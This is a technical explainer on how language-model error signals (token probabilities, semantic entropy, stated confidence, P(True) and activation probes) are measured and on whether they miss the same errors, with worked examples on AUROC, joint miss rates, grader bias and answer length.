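# Do a language model's error signals fail on the same inputs? Token probabilities, repeated sampling, stated confidence and activation probes

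## Four ways to tell that a language model may be wrong

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Its false statements read much like its true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer has trouble telling whether the model is wrong. Researchers have therefore built error signals, which are scores that should be higher when the model's answer is wrong and can be computed without knowing the right answer.

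Most of the literature on error signals studies four kinds. A token-probability signal uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Sampling consistency measures how much several answers to the same question agree in meaning. Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, in words or numbers, when asked. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts errors from the network's internal activations. The first three are output-level signals because they don't require access to the model's internals.

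Every signal misses some errors, and the errors it misses at a given threshold are its blind spot. A developer who runs several signals gains little if their blind spots coincide. Most of the evidence on this comes from short factual questions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that almost all existing methods were developed for single-turn question answering, even though models now carry out long tasks with tools.

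All four signals can be computed for one such question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The scores below for this question are invented for illustration.

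### Token probabilities

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. For a question x and an answer s made of N tokens t₁ to t_N:

p(s | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | t₁, x) × … × p(t_N | t₁ … t_N₋₁, x)

This product shrinks with every added token, so a long answer looks doubtful merely for being long. The usual correction, length normalisation, averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them up:

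L(s | x) = (1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, x)

The exponential of L is a typical probability per token. The exponential of −L is the perplexity, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 error detectors, uses perplexity as its basic token-probability signal.

Suppose the model answers "KRAS G12D" in four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.60. Their product is 0.50 and their geometric mean is 0.84. If the model gives the same answer in a full sentence, adding eight tokens at 0.98 each, the product falls to 0.43 and the geometric mean rises to 0.93. The last letter of the answer still has a probability of 0.60, and only that uncertainty bears on whether the answer is right.

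Farquhar and colleagues normalise by length, but acknowledge that the practice has some empirical success and "little theoretical justification in the literature". Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying* that a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on its length. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that one meaning can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may reflect only a choice between phrasings.

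Confidence scores are less reliable for answers that follow long chains of reasoning. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) reports the expected calibration error of scores on such answers, which is the average gap between the confidence and the actual share of right answers. Standard scores that use every token in the sequence had errors of 32.7% to 42.4%. A score that counts only the tokens at which two models strongly disagreed had an error of 13.0%.

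### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model can draw each token at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues computed the error signal from ten answers per question, drawn at temperature 1 after excluding the least likely tokens. They then drew a separate answer at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer and graded as right or wrong.

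Farquhar and colleagues group the ten answers by meaning, because a word-for-word comparison would count "KRAS G12C" and "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" as a disagreement. A second language model judges whether one answer entails another, given the question, and two answers join the same group only if each entails the other. Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers take nine comparisons if all agree and 45 if no two do.

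Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) log p(C | x)

The sum runs over the groups C. In the full version, p(C | x) comes from adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group. A discrete version uses the share of samples that fall in the group, needs no probabilities at all, and performed about as well in the same experiments. With natural logarithms and ten samples, the discrete version works out as follows:

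- All ten samples give one meaning (10/0): SE = −1 × log 1 = 0.
- Seven give G12D and three give G12C (7/3): SE = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.
- Five give G12D, three G12C and two G12V (5/3/2): SE = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

The highest possible value for ten samples is 2.30, when every answer has a meaning of its own.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that gives one meaning 90% of the time will still produce ten matching samples in about one case out of three. More samples improve the estimate but take more computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimator that reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. Errors can also occur when the samples are grouped by meaning. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others.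 The method grouped these as different meanings and therefore marked an acceptable answer as suspect.

Semantic entropy is one of several measures of sampling consistency. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, average the similarity of every pair of answers instead of grouping them. Many methods draw samples for other purposes and do not belong to this family. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the label "sampling-based" for methods that analyse the variation across answers.

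### Stated confidence and P(True)

The most direct approach is to ask the model how sure it is. The model may reply with a number, or the researcher may infer its confidence from hedges such as "probably". Hobelsberger and colleagues ask for the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single reply. Li and colleagues use a second prompt, which gives the same model the question and its own answer and asks for one number between 0.0 and 1.0. The error signal is one minus that number, so a reply of 0.85 on the Sotorasib answer becomes a risk of 0.15.

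A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it need not match the probabilities of the answer's tokens or how often the model is right. On grade-school mathematics problems, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model stated 98.8% confidence on average but got 65% of the answers right.

P(True) is a self-assessment, like stated confidence, but it is taken from token probabilities instead of from the words of a reply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability the model assigned to the option for True. Because this is the probability of the verdict and not of the answer itself, an answer with a high probability can still receive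 a low P(True).

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word completion, code and mathematics problems. P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but well calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on tasks with short answers and less on code and multi-step mathematics.

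Later papers use the same name for different methods. Farquhar and colleagues list the sampled answers in the prompt and add up to 20 examples labelled with the correct verdict, so their P(True) uses both repeated sampling and labelled data. The "self-evaluation" in Li and colleagues' benchmark uses neither. Only this simpler version tests self-assessment on its own, and a finding about one method may not hold for the other.

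### Activation probes

Inside the model each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, OPT-6.7b and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each. A probe takes one such list, h, and returns a probability of error. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

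p(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training uses answers that someone has marked right or wrong. It adjusts w and b until the output is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. To score the Sotorasib answer, a developer saves the activations at its last token and puts them through the formula.

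Kadavath and colleagues added an output called P(IK), for "I know", to the model and retrained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Azaria and Mitchell left the network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its activations. Their main dataset held 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, from cities to chemical elements, and they always tested on a topic that the classifier had not seen in training. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, where guessing would give 50%. For OPT-6.7b, the 20th layer gave 71% and the last layer 64%. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. They had assembled the statements themselves, so the main test concerned text the model read, but they also ran a separate, smaller test on sentences that a model had generated.

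*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) also uses logistic regression, but trains it to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low instead. Training requires ten samples per question but no answer key. The trained probe needs a single pass through the model, and it works even on the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

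Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with probes that predict correctness, using four question-answering datasets and models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar tasks. On tasks absent from the probes' training data, the semantic entropy probes led by 2.2 to 10.5 points on a 100-point AUROC scale, a measure explained below. One possible reason, Kossen and colleagues suggest, is that a correctness probe picks up features specific to its training data, such as a subject area in which the model does badly. Neither kind of probe did as well as the methods that draw ten samples.

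When the model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the correctness probe's training label is "wrong", but the semantic entropy probe's is "low entropy", the same label as for a fact the model always gets right. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would therefore catch and miss the same errors as semantic entropy itself. The benchmark of Li and colleagues includes a method called semantic entropy probes, but this is a logistic regression fitted to correctness labels, so its scores belong with those of the correctness probes.

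### Access and cost

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the written tokens | None | None |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text only | Typically five to ten samples, plus entailment checks | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A short extra prompt, or a longer reply | None |
| P(True) | Probability of the "True" option | An extra prompt; in the fuller version, samples as well | None, or up to 20 in the prompt |
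| Correctness probe | Activations | One small calculation | Hundreds to thousands for training |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | One small calculation | None, but ten samples per training question |

Access to the model often limits the choice of method before accuracy becomes a consideration. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4's developer did not expose its output probabilities, so they could apply only the discrete version of semantic entropy to it. Probes require an open model or the cooperation of the company that runs the model. Where access is not an obstacle, repeated sampling takes the most computation, which Kossen and colleagues put at five to ten times that of a single answer.

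The last column lists what is needed to compute each score. Acting on a score always requires labels, because you need answers graded by a person or another model to measure how often a threshold raises false alarms.

### AUROC, thresholds and false alarms

The developer turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and flagging every answer that scores at or above it. Raising the threshold lets more errors through, while lowering it raises the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that are flagged.

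For example, a signal might give four wrong answers risks of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and five correct answers risks of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.45 catches three of the four errors and flags one of the five correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 20%. A threshold of 0.65 causes no false alarms but catches only two errors. To catch the fourth error, the developer would have to flag all nine answers.

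AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a signal's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs here, and the wrong answer scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that states 99% for its correct answers and 98% for its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC and very poor calibration.

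Li and colleagues applied their 16 detectors to the same generated answers, which makes the comparison unusually direct. These are their AUROC values for two open models, averaged over eight question-answering datasets:

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.619 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.625 | 0.590 |
| Contradiction between samples and answer | 0.737 | 0.626 |
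| P(True), bare version | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| Correctness probe after Azaria and Mitchell | 0.810 | 0.809 |

The probe scores highest on both models, though Li and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on other questions from the same datasets. Semantic entropy scores lowest, whereas two years earlier Farquhar and colleagues found it well ahead, averaging 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In that comparison, P(True) averaged 0.698 and a logistic regression on the final activations averaged 0.687. The two set-ups differ in the number of samples, the entailment model, the language models and the datasets, which in the newer benchmark include multiple-choice questions. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so neither ranking should be treated as general.

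An AUROC also does not show which errors a signal misses. In the nine-answer example, the AUROC is 0.70 even though one error scores below every correct answer. Two signals with the same AUROC may or may not both miss that error, so a measure of overlap is needed to tell whether they do.

### The same wrong answer in every sample

Finally, suppose the model wrongly answers "KRAS G12D" with a probability of 0.97 on every token, and all ten samples repeat it. A token-probability threshold strict enough to flag this answer would also flag a great many correct ones. Semantic entropy is exactly zero, the lowest possible score, so no threshold can separate this answer from a correct one that the model repeats just as consistently. A confident error is a wrong answer that a named output-level signal rates as safe, and here both token probability and semantic entropy rate the answer as safe.

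Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. Hobelsberger and colleagues give the same warning about their consistency score.

Stated confidence and P(True) are less predictable, since both come from a fresh prompt and could in principle contradict the answer. But if the model learned a false fact in training, it may well rely on that fact again when it grades itself. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. In the fuller version of P(True), the prompt would also include ten matching samples that support the answer.

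An accurate semantic entropy probe would rate the answer as safe, because it learned to predict low entropy for such answers. Only the correctness probe is trained on such answers labelled "wrong", provided its training set contains any. It can flag this answer only if the activations behind a confidently wrong answer differ from those behind a right one.

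## How to measure whether two signals miss the same errors

Researchers often describe two error signals as "correlated" or "complementary", but they measure this in different ways. Some compare how the signals rank all answers, right and wrong. Others look only at the errors and count how often just one signal flags an error, or how often both miss it. Others combine the signals and measure how much detection improves. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of signals.

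### Shared misses and disagreement

Suppose a developer has 1,000 wrong answers and has set a threshold for each of two signals, A and B. A misses 350 of the errors, B misses 400, and their verdicts differ on 250. If both miss m errors, then A alone misses 350 − m and B alone misses 400 − m. These two numbers add up to 250, so:

m = (350 + 400 − 250) / 2 = 250

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
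| A misses | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| A catches | 150 | 500 | 650 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate, the share of errors that both signals miss, is 25%. If the misses were independent, it would be 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%, or 140 errors. The phi coefficient expresses this excess as a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (250 × 500 − 100 × 150) / √(350 × 650 × 400 × 600) ≈ 0.47

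Phi is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both signals miss exactly the same errors. Because A and B miss different numbers of errors, phi can be at most 0.90 here.

The signals disagree on a quarter of the errors, whereas independent signals with these miss rates would disagree on 47%, so they miss more of the same errors than independent signals would. The disagreement rate alone doesn't determine the joint miss rate. Two signals that each miss 125 errors, with none in common, disagree on 250 and jointly miss none. Two that each miss 875 can also disagree on 250, but they jointly miss 750. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports how often pairs of signals disagree on errors, and interpreting that figure requires each signal's own miss rate.

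The joint miss rate is the most relevant of these numbers for oversight because it measures the share of errors that both signals miss. It depends on the thresholds, so a fair comparison uses separate data to set them at the same false-alarm rate for both signals. A precise estimate also requires many errors. An estimate of 25% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 errors, and by about 8 with 100.

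The measures also depend on what counts as an error. Some benchmarks count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that existing methods detect such replies more readily than false answers, so a method can score well mainly by finding them. Suppose the developer adds 200 of these replies to the table and both signals catch them all. The signals still miss the same 250 false answers, but the joint miss rate falls from 25% to 21%, which suggests less overlap, while phi rises from 0.47 to 0.52, which suggests more.

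### Rank correlation over all answers

Spearman's rank correlation needs no threshold, because it ranks the answers by each signal's score and correlates the two rankings. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, computed it for semantic entropy and a correctness probe on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The correlation ranged from 0.34 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.54 for Qwen3 4B across four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They say these moderate values suggest that the two signals capture complementary aspects of uncertainty.

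A rank correlation over all answers cannot establish that two signals miss the same errors. Any two signals that work will tend to score correct answers as safer than wrong ones, and this alone makes them correlate. Suppose signal A flags 65% of 1,000 errors, signal B flags 60% of them, and each flags 10% of 1,000 correct answers. If their flags are independent within each group, the phi coefficient between them is 0.30 over all 2,000 answers but zero on the errors alone.

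If two signals order the correct answers in unrelated ways, their overall rank correlation can be low even though both give their lowest scores to the same small set of errors. Detecting this overlap requires a separate calculation on the errors.

### Incremental gain and the problem of noise

Incremental gain is the improvement in error detection from adding signal B to signal A. The researcher fits one classifier to A's scores and another to the scores of A and B together, then compares their AUROC on new answers. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, apply this measure to hidden states and point out that a signal can detect errors well on its own and still add little to another.

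A developer may prefer to count the additional errors caught. In the table above, flagging an answer whenever either signal fires catches 750 errors, while A alone catches 650. But the pair can also raise more false alarms. If each signal flags 10% of correct answers, the pair flags between 10% and 20%. A fair comparison therefore lowers A's threshold until A alone raises as many false alarms as the pair.

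This comparison guards against mistaking noise for independence. If B were a random number generator that flagged 10% of all answers, its rank correlation with A would be zero, and so would phi. It would disagree with A on 620 of the 1,000 errors, far more than the original B did. It would add no information, even though these measures would make it look like an excellent complement to A.

Real signals can be nearly constant. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a deployed on-device model whose stated confidence averaged about 99% on trivia and mathematics questions. If almost every answer receives the same score, another signal has little variation to correlate with, so a low correlation is not evidence that the two signals draw on separate information.

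Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested the effect of combining weak signals by fitting a logistic regression to the scores of four detectors running on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, AUROC fell from 0.729 for the best single detector to 0.698 for the combination. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, it fell from 0.571 to 0.509. They attribute the losses to amplified noise. They also report a gain on a third dataset, HaluBench, from 0.915 to 0.956, but one of the four detectors alone scores 0.97 there.

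### Choosing the errors with one of the signals

Researchers who study confident errors usually use one signal to decide which errors count as confident. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They then measured how well several signals separated these errors from correct answers, and did the same for errors that varied between samples.

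The experiment tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. The ranges below are AUROC values over the eight model-dataset combinations. The probe was trained and tested on the same dataset and the same kind of error.

| Signal | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
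| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Correctness probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly here because of how the errors were selected. Every chosen error has zero entropy or close to it, while some correct answers have more, so the correct answers look riskier on average. If 70% of the correct answers also had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.35. Two of the eight values are slightly above 0.5, presumably because the scores and the selection used different samples. Token probability also performs worse, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will also repeat that answer. The probe has the weakest direct tie to the selection rule, and its performance drops the least.

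The probe's scores on these errors are still evidence that it can find some of them, but the experiment cannot show that probes miss fewer errors overall. When errors are selected because one signal missed them, that signal catches none of them by definition, so it looks worse than any signal that catches some. In the table of 1,000 errors, B catches 100 (29%) of the 350 errors that A misses, and A catches 150 (38%) of the 400 that B misses.

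The remedy is to run the test in reverse as well. A researcher would train a probe on one set of questions, apply it to another, and keep only the answers it rates as safe, both right and wrong. They would then measure how well semantic entropy and token probability separate right from wrong within this group. This selection would put the probe at a disadvantage and favour the output-level signals. If the signals tend to miss the same errors, each will do badly on the errors the other misses; otherwise, each will catch a good share of them. Tan and colleagues selected errors only by consistency, so their results cover half of the comparison.

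### Errors among the answers rated safest

An automated system that must rarely be wrong relies mostly on the answers with the lowest risk scores. A signal can have a respectable AUROC and still fail there. Suppose it sorts 1,000 answers into three levels of risk:

| Risk level | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 490 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Medium | 140 | 50 | 26% |
| High | 70 | 180 | 72% |

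The AUROC is 0.79, but one in eight of the 560 answers rated safest is wrong. These answers all have the same score, so no threshold can bring the error rate below one in eight. A developer who wants at most 5% errors would have to withhold every answer.

Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They plotted risk–coverage curves, which show the error rate among the answers a system gives against the share of questions it answers. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate down to 15% while the system still answered a meaningful share of the questions. When they used one part of the data to set thresholds for strict error-rate targets, the error rate on the test data stayed well above those targets. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B gave many wrong answers with a semantic entropy of zero, even though the signal's AUROC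 for that model was 0.844.

Two signals should therefore be compared on the answers each scores as low-risk, because a wrong answer that both score as low-risk goes out unchecked. The signals can look complementary on average even when their lowest-risk answers contain the same errors.

### Grading errors

All these measures assume that someone has correctly sorted the answers into right and wrong. Because the datasets contain thousands of answers, researchers usually automate the grading. A common tool is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share, in the same order but with gaps allowed:

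F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The grader accepts an answer if F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. For the question about the target of Sotorasib, with "KRAS G12C" as the reference, three possible answers score as follows:

- "KRAS G12D", which is wrong: 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50.
- "The target of Sotorasib is KRAS G12C", which is right: 2 × 2 / (7 + 2) = 0.44.
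- "Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and the target it blocks is KRAS G12C", which is also right: 2 × 2 / (13 + 2) = 0.27.

At a threshold of 0.3 the grader accepts the wrong answer and rejects the last one. At 0.5 it accepts only the wrong answer.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They applied eight error signals to four models with about 7 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets, and graded the answers in seven ways. Four people also graded each of 450 answers from one of the models. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 agreed with the human graders no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 to 0.85 between a judge model with 72 billion parameters and the human graders, and 0.83 to 0.86 among the human graders themselves.

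Santilli and colleagues also worked out what grading errors do to AUROC. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to the signal's score, their formula simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71, and a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.64. Both move towards chance (0.5), but their order stays the same.

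In an extreme case, Mittal and Mittal (2026, *Does the Ranking Hold?*) tested four detectors on two models with 3 billion parameters. The detectors scored 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where a grader based on word overlap marked about 60% of the answers as right. Published accuracies for models of this size are below 30%, so they blame the grader. But their TriviaQA scores are imprecise, because the two models got only 5 and 12 of the 200 questions right.

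Random grading errors distort the joint miss rate more. When a grader marks a right answer as wrong, good signals will rate that answer as safe, so it is counted as an error that both missed. If 100 of the 1,000 errors above are really right answers, and both signals rate 80 of those as safe, the true joint miss rate is 170 out of 900, or 19%, instead of 25%. The answers most worth checking by hand are therefore those that the grader rejects but every signal rates as safe.

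### Answer length

Grading errors are harder to correct for when they depend on something that also affects the signals. Answer length is the best-documented example. ROUGE-L gives long answers lower scores, and the probability of a whole answer also falls with length. Santilli and colleagues prove that a shared bias of this kind raises the measured AUROC above its true value. In their experiments, answer length alone was a competitive error signal under several graders based on word overlap, but ranked last when judge models graded the answers.

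Santilli and colleagues' rank correlations also show that a biased grader can create overlap between signals. They trained two probes on the same kind of activations, one with labels from ROUGE-L and the other with labels from the judge model. The ROUGE-L probe had a correlation of 0.7 in absolute value with answer length and 0.7 with sequence probability, while the other probe's correlations were 0.0 and 0.1. The two probes had a correlation of 0.1 with each other. The ROUGE-L results alone would suggest that probes mostly repeat the information in token probabilities.

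*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L with a judge model on about 11,600 questions from three datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the higher one, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, so changing the grader widened the gap between the two signals from 0.016 to 0.145.

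Janiak and colleagues isolated the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed only their length. After four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. They also had people grade 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two automatic graders disagreed. Of the answers ROUGE-L marked as wrong, 40% were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge model marked as wrong. Both shares would probably be higher on a random sample, but even a judge model can mark correct answers as wrong.

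Answer length can make two signals look more or less related than they are. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that on Llama, length correlates at 0.84 with perplexity and 0.44 with semantic entropy. If the two signals shared only a linear dependence on length, they would still correlate at 0.84 × 0.44 = 0.37. On Mistral, the correlations with length are −0.42 and 0.63, so the same calculation gives −0.26. Length alone would then make the signals look related on one model and opposed on the other. Comparing the signals among answers of similar length would remove most of this effect.

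The two studies reached different results on whether answer length is a useful signal when a judge model does the grading. Santilli and colleagues found almost no relation between length and correctness. Janiak and colleagues found that length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 on Mistral, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. One possible reason is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as errors, and a refusal is often longer than a two-word answer, but neither study tested this. The prompts also differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for one complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary.

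### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some benchmarks supply true and false answers instead of having the model write its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets and found that four of them place answer text in the prompt. As a control, they built a score using only the similarity in wording between the false answer and the reference answer. On HaluEval, one of these four datasets, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. One of their probes scored 0.96 on the supplied answers, but 0.62 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers.

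If the wording of a dataset reveals which answers are false, all signals that can detect that wording will tend to agree. Two probes that both score above 0.95 on such a dataset must catch mostly the same false answers, but that doesn't show whether they would agree on a model's own errors. A signal that doesn't depend on wording may stay near 0.5 and appear independent of the probes, but only because detecting the wording is a different task from detecting the model's errors.

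Using answers written by the model removes this problem but leaves others. On HaluBench, which uses such answers, a probe modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, while log-probability, P(True) and a consistency check scored between 0.54 and 0.60. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report conflicting scores for their text control on this dataset, about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another, so it is unclear how much of the probe's lead comes from wording. The output-level signals are also barely better than chance on this dataset, so their disagreement with the probe is mostly noise.

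RAGTruth has a similar weakness. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that leading detectors scored highly on it largely because of a spurious correlation in the data. When they controlled for this correlation, the detectors did no better than simple linear probes. All the methods they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data.

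## The case for a shared blind spot

A model's token probabilities, repeated samples, stated confidence and activations all depend on what it learned in training. If it learned something false, all four signals might indicate that the resulting wrong answer is correct.

### The common-cause argument

A model trained on text learns to associate names, places, dates and other things that often occur together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. The two names often appear in the same text, so a model may state that Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu.

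The argument's first premise is that every error signal reflects how strongly the model associates its answer with the question. A strong association gives the answer's tokens high probabilities, and repeated samples agree because they come from those probabilities. A model that rates its own answer relies on the same associations, and a probe uses the activations that produced the answer. The second premise is that a false association can be as strong as a true one, because training teaches a model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true. It seems to follow that no signal from the model can separate a falsehood from a fact when the model's associations for both are equally strong.

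Strictly, this conclusion needs more than the first premise provides. The signals must reflect the strength of the association and nothing else that bears on the truth. Let a be the strength of the association, y whether the answer is right, and s₁ to s₄ the scores of the four signals. The condition is:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | a, y) = P(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ | a)

Right and wrong answers with equally strong associations then have the same distribution of scores. Among these answers, every signal has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does any classifier trained on all four. The signals can still do well over all answers, because wrong answers usually have weaker associations.

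Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 errors come from strong associations and 700 from weak ones. Each signal flags 90% of the weak errors, but only 10% of the strongly associated answers, whether they are right or wrong. It therefore misses 270 strong errors and 70 weak ones, or 34% of the total. If the signals' flags are independent within each group, the joint miss rates are:

| Signals combined | Joint miss rate | If all misses were independent |
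|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 25% | 12% |
| 4 | 20% | 1% |

Nearly all the errors that all four signals miss come from strong associations. Together, the signals flag 34% of the errors that come from strong associations, but they also flag 34% of the correct answers with equally strong associations, so within that group they do no better than flagging answers at random.

If even one signal had another source of information about the truth, the four signals would not all share a blind spot. Activation probes are the most likely exception, because activations contain much more information than the output probabilities that the model computes from them.

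### Uncertainty methods as clustering

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) defend the first premise for several output-level signals. They argue that the main uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which sorts unlabelled items into groups. A clustering algorithm can measure how tightly its groups hold together, but not whether they correspond to anything real. Similarly, these methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, without checking them against the facts.

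Semantic entropy is the clearest case, since it explicitly groups answers by meaning. Another family of methods builds a graph in which each sampled answer is a point and similar answers have strong links. It estimates the number of meanings from the eigenvalues λ of a matrix derived from the graph, the normalised Laplacian:

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

If ten answers form two groups, with full similarity inside each group and none between them, two eigenvalues are 0 and eight are 1, so U = 2. If all ten answers agree, U = 1, the lowest possible value, whether or not the shared answer is right.

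The argument is weaker for P(True), which does not group answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that P(True) tests whether an answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's activations. In their plot of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's activations as it judges answers to QASC, a set of school science questions, answers with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. But the model computes P(True) from those activations, so some separation is inevitable. The plot also doesn't show how the clusters relate to right and wrong answers.

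Farquhar and colleagues had already accepted this limit for semantic entropy when they excluded repeated errors from its scope. The position paper extends the limit to other methods, but places token-level entropy, groups of separately trained models and classifiers trained on labelled activations (probes) outside its clustering framework. It recommends probes because correctness labels tie their scores to the facts. The paper therefore supports the first premise for sampling consistency and, less firmly, for P(True), but treats probes as part of the remedy.

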